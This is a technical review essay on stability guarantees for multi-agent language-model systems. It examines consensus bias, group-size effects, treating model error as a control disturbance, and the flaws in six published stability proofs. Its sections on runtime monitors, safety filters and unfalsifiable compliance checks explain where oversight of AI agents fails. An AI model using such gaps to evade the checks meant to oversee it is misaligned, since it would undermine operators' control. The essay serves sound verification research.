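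At low temperature, agents agree fastest and reruns look most alike, but bias is also strongest. A test that rewards speed and repeatability would favour these settings. Mixing models involves a similar trade-off. Okawa found that biased consensus was weaker in groups of three when the agents were different models. In the health scenario without roles, Shimao and colleagues found that mixed committees diverged more from run to run.

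### Results that change with group size

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. (This is Ariel Flint, not the Alex Flint who defined optimizing systems.) In their game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five encounters and isn't told to make the whole group agree.

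With two words and five remembered encounters, there are only 1,365 possible memories, so Flint and colleagues could measure how likely the model was to choose each word with each memory. They used the resulting table of probabilities to simulate very large groups without calling the model again, and they checked the simulations against direct runs of the models.

One study tested four models on 11 pairs of words, with 1,000 runs in groups of 24 agents. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference and sometimes created a preference where single agents had almost none. It could also reverse a preference. For example, single copies of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay".

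For copies of GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the outcome became more predictable as the group grew:

| Agents | Share of runs that agreed on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In one case, the same word always won with a thousand agents, but someone who tested only groups of three would conclude that either word could win. The group size at which one word always won ranged from 2 agents for one model and pair of words to about 10,000 for another, so no single test size is large enough for every case.

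Convergence can also disappear as a group grows. Given the words "old" and "young", or "less" and "more", small groups of Llama agents always agreed on one word, but large groups often didn't. To explain this, Flint and colleagues wrote a differential equation for the share of agents with each memory in the limit of infinite group size. For "less" and "more", both states of full agreement are unstable, so a large group stays mixed. A small group can still reach agreement by chance, much as a few coin tosses can all come up heads. For most other combinations, either only one state of agreement is stable, or both are and the starting preferences determine which one a large group reaches.

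All agents in a group were copies of one model, any two could meet, and the task was artificial. Group size had the same effect in a version where agents also gave short reasons, but Flint and colleagues couldn't test whether preferences also reversed in that version. Their results show that we can't assume a test with ten agents carries over to a thousand, but they don't predict what a thousand agents writing software would do.

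### Treating a language model as a disturbance

The systems above have language models inside the feedback loop. For the scheme in which a model only sets targets or limits for a conventional controller, Du and Chan write the model's output as the ideal value plus an error δ, and assume

P(|δ| > ε) ≤ β(ε),

where β(ε) limits how often the error exceeds ε. If the controller's command changes by at most L per unit of error, the physical system receives a disturbance of at most L|δ|. Input-to-state stability then limits the effect on the state.

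In the earlier rule x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + w(t), if L is 2 and δ never exceeds 0.5, then w never exceeds 1, and the state again ends up within any distance greater than 5 of its target. If one error in a hundred is larger, about ten such errors will occur over 1,000 rounds, and the bound of 5 will almost certainly fail at some point. But the system recovers. For example, if a disturbance of 20 arrives when the state is at 5, the state jumps to 24 and is below 6 again within 14 rounds, provided that no other large disturbance arrives. Designers who know how often large errors occur can therefore promise how often and for how long the state will be outside its usual range.

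The error must also stay bounded when the state is far from its target. Suppose a model makes worse decisions as the state moves away from its target, so that the disturbance can be as large as 1 + 0.25|x|. In the worst case, the state is then multiplied by 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 each round and grows without limit. An error that depends on the state is part of the feedback loop, so the small-gain theorem has to cover it.

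Measuring δ requires knowing the ideal value. An engineer can often calculate the best temperature setting for a building afterwards, but an open policy question may have no ideal answer. Where one exists, Du and Chan suggest *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to set a limit for the next one. If 999 past errors and the next error are equally likely to come in any order, the next one has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the tenth-largest past error. This works for any distribution of errors.

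The assumption about order can fail because an agent's decisions change the situations it meets later, and a growing transcript makes round 500 unlike round 5. Errors measured in short test conversations may therefore be a poor guide to errors in long ones. Each measured error should come from a separate run, at a comparable stage, with the same other agents present.

Software can also impose a bound by rejecting every value outside a permitted range. This removes the need to estimate the largest error, but the stability proof must cover every permitted value and every order in which the model could switch between them.

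A model update invalidates the measurements because they were made on a different system, so 300 clean runs of the previous version establish nothing about the new one's failure rate. Comparing the two versions one agent at a time doesn't show whether groups will behave the same way. Flint and colleagues' four models had nearly identical individual preferences between "her" and "his", but groups agreed on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two. Someone therefore has to test the group again after an update. In a task as small as Flint and colleagues', that could mean measuring the 1,365 probabilities again and repeating the simulations. In most real tasks it means new runs, and if the provider can change the model without notice, the operator may not know they are needed.

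### What a runtime monitor adds

A monitor checks the system while it runs, so it can detect conditions that no test included. It is most useful when it checks a proof's assumptions as well as the state. In the example above, the proof assumes that w never exceeds 1. If the state goes from 5 to 6.5, the monitor can calculate that w was 6.5 − 4 = 2.5. The state may still be harmless, but the guarantee no longer applies.

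A monitor can mislead if it tracks the wrong quantity. In the earlier matrix example, a monitor that tracked the ordinary length instead of the weighted one would raise a false alarm in the first round. A monitor that tracked only the gap between averaging agents would miss a drift they all shared, so it would also have to compare their mean with an outside reference. Okawa's biased groups need the same comparison, because a monitor that measured only agreement would rate them healthiest.

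Du and Chan describe monitors that can also intervene. One kind translates safety rules into formal logic and blocks any action that would break them. Another uses a *control barrier function*, a function of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. A filter changes each command as little as possible before it takes effect, to keep the state in that region. This guarantees that the state stays bounded, but not that it converges, and it requires a model of how commands affect the state. Engineers have such models for drones and power grids, but nobody has one for how a sentence affects a group of language models.

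An intervention also needs enough time to act and a safe alternative to switch to. Suppose a monitor switches to a backup controller when |x| exceeds 10, and the largest possible disturbance is 20. The state can go from 10 to 28 in one round, before the monitor reacts, so the backup must be stable from 28. If the monitor is a language model that takes three rounds to respond, the state can reach about 54. If the monitor switches back as soon as the state looks normal, the dwell time between switches may be too short for stability.

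## Published stability claims for language-model agents, examined

Six recent works claim stability for language-model agents or for equations meant to describe them. In *Recursive Knowledge Synthesis for Multi-LLM Systems*, Shigemura (2025) had chatbots check one another's drafts. *AOI* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a team of agents that diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud software. In *Many Minds, One Path* (March 2026), Yu, Liu and colleagues let language models vote on how to control simulated robots, traffic lights and power grids.

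*Graph-Theoretic Agreement Framework for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Javed, 2026) starts from an equation for agents that criticise one another. *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (Nagaraj, 2026) starts from an equation for continually adapting generative models that one institution runs side by side. *Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for defending company networks, with a computer-checked stability proof.

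| Work | State | Dynamics | Property claimed | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Condition of the robots, traffic or grid | A simulator, with votes and trained controllers | "Long-term stability" | Test scores |
| Shigemura | A text, treated as a point in a space | Three chatbot roles in turn | Contraction to one fixed point | Banach's theorem and 47 trials |
| Bai and colleagues | A summary of an incident | Repeated compression | Practical stability | A theorem that assumes contraction |
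| Javed | Each agent's leaning between two answers | A linear differential equation | Agreement on one answer | Theorems and tests on small models |
| Nagaraj | A list of numbers for each model | A linear equation with noise | Stability below a critical coupling | A proof, and simulations of the same equation |
| Prinos and colleagues | Quantities computed from a map of attack paths | Fixed tools and lists of permitted actions | Input-to-state stability | A proof in Lean, and tests on 282 maps |

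### Stability as a test score

Yu and colleagues test for "long-term stability" rather than prove it. Their stability rate is the share of test episodes in which every critical quantity stays within set limits, such as a payload tilt below 5 degrees or a voltage within 5% of its nominal value. This is a claim of boundedness over a limited time from random starts, which tests can support directly, and the limits are tight enough to make it informative.

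In LLMASC, the system built by Yu and colleagues, a language model proposes a strategy for each agent based on a written description of what that agent observes. The agents adopt the majority's proposal, and controllers trained by reinforcement learning carry it out. The table shows stability rates from 100 test episodes per setting. MAPPO is the strongest of the three learning methods they compared with LLMASC.

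| Task | LLMASC | MAPPO | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots carrying a load | 78% | 54% | 56% |
| Traffic lights | 93% | 83% | 82% |
| Power grid | 75% | 64% | 56% |

The advertised 44% improvement is the increase from MAPPO's 54% to 78%. Hand-written rules did slightly better than MAPPO, so the improvement over the best alternative is 39%, or 22 percentage points. With 100 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the 78% is 69% to 85%.

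Yu and colleagues motivate their work with systems that must stay stable for weeks, months or years. Their robots walked for over 1,000 steps, a little under two minutes of simulated time. If each further stretch of that length carried the same 22% risk of failure, 8% of runs would get through ten of them.

Training adds a penalty for instability, but this doesn't guarantee stability either, because the penalty is discounted. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a penalty that grows by 0.5% every step forever adds up to a discounted total only about twice that of a penalty that stays at its initial value.

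The language model also takes about 1.6 seconds to respond, or 16 robot steps. Yu and colleagues reply that the robots' radar detects the terrain 25 steps ahead, which helps with the terrain, but the radar can't show how the load will be tilting 16 steps later. Du and Chan suggest modelling the occasional calls to the model as irregular sampling, for which control theory has separate stability proofs.

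Yu and colleagues tested groups of different sizes, and the stability rate fell from 90% with two robots to 78% with three and 72% with nine.

### Contraction by assumption

Shigemura's system passes a text through three roles. The first writes or revises it, the second checks its logic, and the third audits it for transparency and safety before returning it to the first. Shigemura requires the whole cycle to be a contraction, so that Banach's theorem gives a single fixed point. The first two roles may push texts slightly further apart, so the audit has to bring them closer together by more than enough to compensate. Shigemura gives the audit this property by definition, as a projection that forces each text towards the set of texts that meet the transparency standard.

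A projection isn't enough to make runs from different starts converge to the same result. It changes only the texts that fail the audit, so two texts that pass stay as far apart as before. Suppose the first two roles multiply a number by 1.1 and the audit clips the result to between −10 and 10. A run that starts at 1 rises to 10 and stays there, while a run that starts at −1 falls to −10. Every run converges and every result passes the audit, but the distance between these two runs grows from 2 to 20.

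To estimate the contraction factor, someone would have to start the same task from two different drafts and measure the distance between them before and after each cycle. Shigemura's four metrics are a transparency score, the rate at which the system detects deviations, the rate at which it corrects them, and a weighted sum of these three. None of them measures the distance between drafts. Shigemura treats high transparency scores as validation of the contraction, but two very different texts can both be transparent.

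Shigemura ran 47 trials in October 2025, and about 89% converged, which fits 42 out of 47 (95% confidence interval 77% to 95%). Under a true contraction, every trial would converge given enough cycles, so the other five either count against the theory or stopped too early. The 42 successes are weak evidence for the theory because they don't show that starting from a different draft would have led to the same text.

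A human supervisor was also part of the loop. The supervisor carried every text from one session to the next, reviewed and filtered it, resolved leftover inconsistencies, and prompted the chatbots towards consensus. The supervisor also assigned the transparency scores, using a written rubric. The dynamics therefore include the supervisor's judgement, and the 89% result applies to a person working with chatbots. Shigemura is open about this and regards the manual transfers as a safety feature because they prevent uncontrolled feedback between models.

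Some details of the trials are hard to reconcile. Shigemura assigns the roles to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, but later describes the core implementation as separate sessions of ChatGPT Plus. Transparency reached 0.8 in about 68% of trials, yet a bias term, defined as 1 minus the normalised transparency score, reportedly stayed below 0.2 throughout. Unless the normalisation changes the scale, that would require a score above 0.8 every time. The companies could also have updated their chatbots during the month, so the dynamics may have changed between trials.

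Bai and colleagues state their contraction assumption explicitly. Their system repeatedly compresses the record of an incident so that the agents can keep track of it. They assume that some summary C* stays unchanged under compression, and that any other record C ends up at a distance of at most

a·|C − C*| + e

from C*, where a is below 1 and e is the language model's error. Practical stability follows, with a residue of e/(1 − a), as it did for contraction with error. The theorem is correct, but nearly all of its content is in the assumption. The reason given for a < 1 is that the compressor's windows overlap by more than half, and the link between overlap and a is itself an assumption.

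Convergence to a single C* would also be bad for this system, because the records of different incidents would become alike. With a = 0.5, ten compressions reduce the starting distances to about a thousandth, and any two summaries are then at most about 4e apart. Either the summary of a disk failure becomes nearly the same as that of a network fault, or e is so large that the bound is useless. A better theorem would bound the distance between the summary and the full record, and treat new log entries as inputs.

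Bai and colleagues report that compression shortened the context by 72.4% and preserved 92.8% of the diagnostic information. If each compression preserves 92.8% of what the previous one left, about 47% would remain after ten. Their system also completed 94.2% of its tasks and cut the average repair time by 34.4% compared with the strongest alternative. These results are useful, but they don't estimate a or e.

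A second theorem in the same work concerns the scheduler, which decides when to gather evidence and when to act. According to the theorem, the scheduler's expected completion time can get as close as desired to that of the best fixed schedule, or beat it. This doesn't follow from the listed assumptions. They tie completion time to the average state of the task queue only to within a margin b, so two schedulers with identical queues could differ in completion time by 2b. Another assumption limits the scheduler's regret, but nothing connects the reward used to define that regret to completion time. The conclusion requires either that b be zero or that a further assumption link this reward to completion time.

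### Agents that criticise one another

Javed's state is a number xᵢ for each agent, the log-odds that it favours one answer over another. Zero means undecided. The weight σᵢⱼ is positive if agent j supports agent i and negative if j criticises i. In matrix form, Javed's equation amounts to

xᵢ′ = sum over j of (σᵢⱼxⱼ − |σᵢⱼ|xᵢ).

Each agent moves towards its supporters' positions and towards the opposite of its critics' positions.

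A group is *structurally balanced* if every loop contains an even number of critical links. The agents then form two camps, with support inside each and criticism only between them (one camp may be empty). The control theorist Claudio Altafini had already shown that if such a group is connected, its camps settle at opposite values, x* and −x*. Javed's fast algorithm for checking balance is useful if this model applies.

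Javed, however, wants agreement on one answer, and presents a theorem that balanced groups reach it when the two camps have unequal total expertise and one part of the network directly or indirectly influences all the rest. The theorem is false for the equation above. Suppose all agents hold the same value α, and one of them receives criticism with a total weight of c. That agent's value changes at a rate of −2cα, so agreement is an equilibrium only at α = 0, which is indecision. For example, two agents that start at 3 and 1 and criticise each other with weight 1 end up at 1 and −1. Giving one of them more expertise doesn't change this result, because expertise doesn't appear in the equation.

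Javed predicts that unbalanced groups will oscillate endlessly or diverge, but neither can happen under the equation. The largest |xᵢ| never rises, because the agent furthest from zero only moves towards values no larger in magnitude than its own. A standard bound on eigenvalues rules out endless oscillation. When five agents all criticise one another with weight 1, their differences shrink like e^(−3t) and their average like e^(−8t), so they all become undecided, which is a form of agreement.

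Javed also writes the update in a second form, with the sign of σ attached to xᵢ instead of xⱼ. The two forms agree for support but not for criticism. In the second form, the differences between the same five agents grow like e^(3t) and their average grows like e^(8t), again without cycles.

The confusion affects Javed's examples. In one, a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer form a loop whose only critical link runs from the reviewer to the planner. Javed expects the four to rewrite the software forever, but with weights of 1, the matrix equation makes all four values decay to zero, halving in size about every 2.4 units of time.

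Javed tested groups of small language models on school mathematics problems across 5,000 sessions. The table gives results for five copies of LLaMA-3-8B on the GSM8K benchmark.

| Arrangement | Correct answers | Runs that converged |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 78.1% | Not applicable |
| Independent answers and a majority vote | 84.5% | 100% |
| All agents criticise one another | 0.0% | 0% |
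| Overlapping groups of three, with repair | 92.4% | 100% |

The third row is evidence against the equation, which predicts that such a group settles. Javed instead reports oscillations lasting more than 50 rounds. A single copy answers 78.1% correctly, so the score of exactly 0% probably means that runs without agreement were counted as wrong. If so, the score is a second measure of non-convergence.

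The repair in the last row happens at round 60, when a supervising program changes the influence between two agents. The added term pulls the two towards each other, which is ordinary averaging. The result might show that a group recovers when someone tells two critics to cooperate. A fair comparison would give the group in the third row a similar instruction.

Showing that language models obey the equation would take a different experiment, one that estimates the weights σ from some debates and uses them to predict the log-odds in each round of other debates. School mathematics is also an awkward choice of task, because its answers are numbers, while the state measures a leaning between two options. Javed acknowledges that random text generation could push a group away from agreement and that the proofs assume a fixed network.

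### A threshold that depends on a sign

In Nagaraj's model, each generative model has a state that random learning noise disturbs and that decays towards a reference point at rate α. The models also influence one another with strength γ. Let w be one model's distance from equilibrium and m the average of its neighbours' distances. Without the noise, the equation is

w′ = −αw − γm.

We can find when the group becomes unstable by considering patterns in which the average of each model's neighbours is the same multiple ν of the model's own value, so that m = νw. The equation then becomes w′ = −(α + γν)w. If ν is negative, the pattern grows once γ exceeds α/|ν|, so the most negative ν sets the threshold for instability.

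If all five models are neighbours and their values add up to zero, the other four models average −w/4 when one model has value w. This makes ν −0.25, so with Nagaraj's α = 0.10 the threshold is 0.10/0.25 = 0.40. In a star, the hub can be at 1 and the four outer models at −1, so ν is −1 and the threshold is 0.10. In a ring of five, the most negative ν is cos(4π/5), or about −0.809, because five models can't alternate between plus and minus all the way around.

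| Network of five models | Most negative ν | Threshold for γ | Threshold in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −0.25 | 0.40 | 0.404 |
| Ring | −0.809 | 0.124 | 0.120 |
| Star | −1 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

Nagaraj concludes that a star tolerates the least coupling, and notes that the simulations compare networks at only one size. The strict ranking doesn't hold at every size, because a ring with an even number of models can alternate perfectly and so has the same threshold as a star, 0.10.

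The derivation is correct, but everything depends on the minus sign in front of γm. Nagaraj describes the coupling as pulling each model towards a weighted average of a shared target and the other models. In the equation, however, a model moves down when its neighbours are above the target and up when they are below it. If the models were pulled towards one another in the usual way, the equation would be

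w′ = −αw + γ(m − w).

A pattern with m = νw then decays at rate α + γ(1 − ν). An average can't be larger than the largest value in it, so ν is never above 1 and the rate is never below α. The group is therefore stable at every coupling strength in all three networks. Pulling the agents only towards the shared target also removes the threshold, with a decay rate of α + γ.

The published sign could suit some systems, such as a group in which each model compensates for the others' errors. Two models on opposite sides of the target would then push each other further from it. An institution would have to find out which kind of coupling its system has before it could use the threshold, and it is not obvious that shared training data or a shared reward signal would produce the compensating kind.

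Nagaraj openly states the other limits. The equation assumes that all models decay at the same rate and that every effect is linear. The state shouldn't be read as all of a model's weights, because setting them all to zero would destroy the model. The simulations run the same equation as the proof, so they check the algebra, but Nagaraj says they are not evidence about real models. The paper also corrects an earlier draft whose test would have certified some unstable star networks as stable.

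A further argument is that checking models one at a time can miss a shared drift. In the simulation, ten uncoupled models all drift the same way, and each one's V rises to about 1.7 times its normal level. None reaches its own alarm threshold of twice the normal level, but the total passes the joint threshold of 1.5 times normal. Much of this difference comes from the choice of thresholds. If the individual thresholds had also been 1.5 times normal, nine of the ten models would have raised an alarm. The joint measure does have a real advantage, because adding up V across many models partly cancels the noise.

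### A check that cannot fail

Nagaraj also shows that a regulator could not usefully monitor such a group by checking the drift condition at regular intervals (epochs) using the models' current states, because the check passes whatever those states are. For example, if the expected rate of change of V for five uncoupled models is −0.2V + 0.025, and the check requires it to be below −0.1V + 0.025, the group passes by a margin of 0.1V. That margin is 0.0125 at a typical V of 0.125 and 100 at a V of 1,000, so the group passes most easily when its states have grown very large.

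The check uses the declared equation to calculate how V should change, without measuring whether V actually falls, so the declared coefficients determine its result. Nagaraj therefore recommends verifying the coefficients once each time the configuration changes. But later in the paper, Nagaraj still tells institutions to submit the same check daily and to alert a risk committee if it fails.

Nagaraj instead proposes checking whether V itself stays below a bound derived from the drift condition. This check can fail, but the bound applies to the average of V, and individual values vary around the average. For the five uncoupled models, with four numbers each, the best such bound equals the average. V would exceed it about 46% of the time even if nothing were wrong, so a usable alarm needs a higher limit.

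An institution may want to keep its coupling matrix secret, so Nagaraj proposes a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone of a fact without revealing the data behind it. Here, the institution proves that a certain symmetric matrix S, built from the coupling, has only positive eigenvalues. It does this by supplying a triangular matrix L, hidden inside the proof, with LLᵀ = S. In ordinary arithmetic, such an L with a nonzero diagonal exists only if the eigenvalues of S are positive.

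But these proofs use arithmetic that wraps round at a prime number, and the conditions Nagaraj lists don't rule out false certificates. Take the prime 7 and two coupled models with α = 2 and γ = 3, above the threshold of 2. S has rows (2, 3) and (3, 2), and one of its eigenvalues is −1. Let L have rows (3, 0) and (1, 1). Then LLᵀ has rows (9, 3) and (3, 2), and because 9 wraps round to 2, the proof accepts LLᵀ as equal to S. The squares of L's diagonal entries wrap round to 2 and 1, which both count as positive, so L passes that test too. False certificates also exist for the enormous primes that real systems use. Limiting the size of L's entries so that nothing wraps round would rule them out.

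Even a sound proof of this kind would apply only to the matrix that the institution declared. Measurements would be needed to show whether the models actually influence one another in that way.

### A proof over a list of permitted actions

Prinos and colleagues avoid modelling how a language model writes. Their system adjusts the policies of endpoint detection and response software, which monitors a company's computers for signs of attack. The language model gets its analysis from fixed tools. One calculates the best response to an opponent, another updates estimates of what the attacker is doing, and others work on an *attack graph*, a map of the routes an attacker could take through the network. The model then chooses from a finite list of actions, which the software enforces.

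A proof can now cover every choice the model could make. In a simplified example, suppose v is the attacker's expected payoff, each permitted action multiplies v by 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5, and the attacker can then add at most 1. Whatever the model chooses, the next value is at most 0.9v + 1, so v eventually falls below any number above 10. The order of the choices doesn't matter, because the same Lyapunov function works for all of them. This limit of 10 holds even if the model picks actions at random, and always picking the action that multiplies v by 0.5 lowers it to 2.

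The guarantee is therefore separate from the quality of the defence, as the tests by Prinos and colleagues also show. With Claude Sonnet 4 making the choices, the attacker's expected payoff was 59% lower than with a simple rule-based controller, and it was identical in all 40 runs at four temperature settings. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 settled on worse defences in another 40 runs but also stayed within the list. If the runs are independent, 40 without an exception are still consistent with an exception rate of up to about 7%.

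The Lean proof has no gaps and establishes input-to-state stability when an intelligent attacker causes the disturbances. Two corollaries extend the result to any controller and any attacker that choose from the lists. This is the strongest formal result of the six because software can enforce its assumption about the language model.

The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who uses a method missing from the list or a route missing from the graph. It also doesn't cover a tool whose code differs from its definition in Lean, or a policy change that doesn't have its modelled effect on a real computer. Prinos and colleagues checked their claims on 282 attack graphs from real companies and found that the claims held with some margin. This supports the idea that the conditions are realistic for networks as the graphs describe them, but the check can't detect anything the graphs leave out.

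If the attacker's payoff has a built-in maximum, the bound is informative only when it is below that maximum.

Horizon3 (2026), the security company behind the work, says in its announcement that the proofs show the system stays stable "even when attackers try new tactics", but the corollaries cover only attackers who choose from the list. The company also reports that the models never proposed an action outside the approved list in more than 420 deployments. Because the software enforces the list, actions chosen at random would also stay within it.

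According to Horizon3, every policy change on more than 250 attack graphs strictly improved the defender's position, and the system needed about three rounds on average. With finitely many configurations, such changes must eventually stop, as in a potential game, but they can stop at a poor configuration, which may be what happened with Haiku. Improvement is measured by the attacker's expected payoff, which doesn't include the disruption from blocking a program that employees need.
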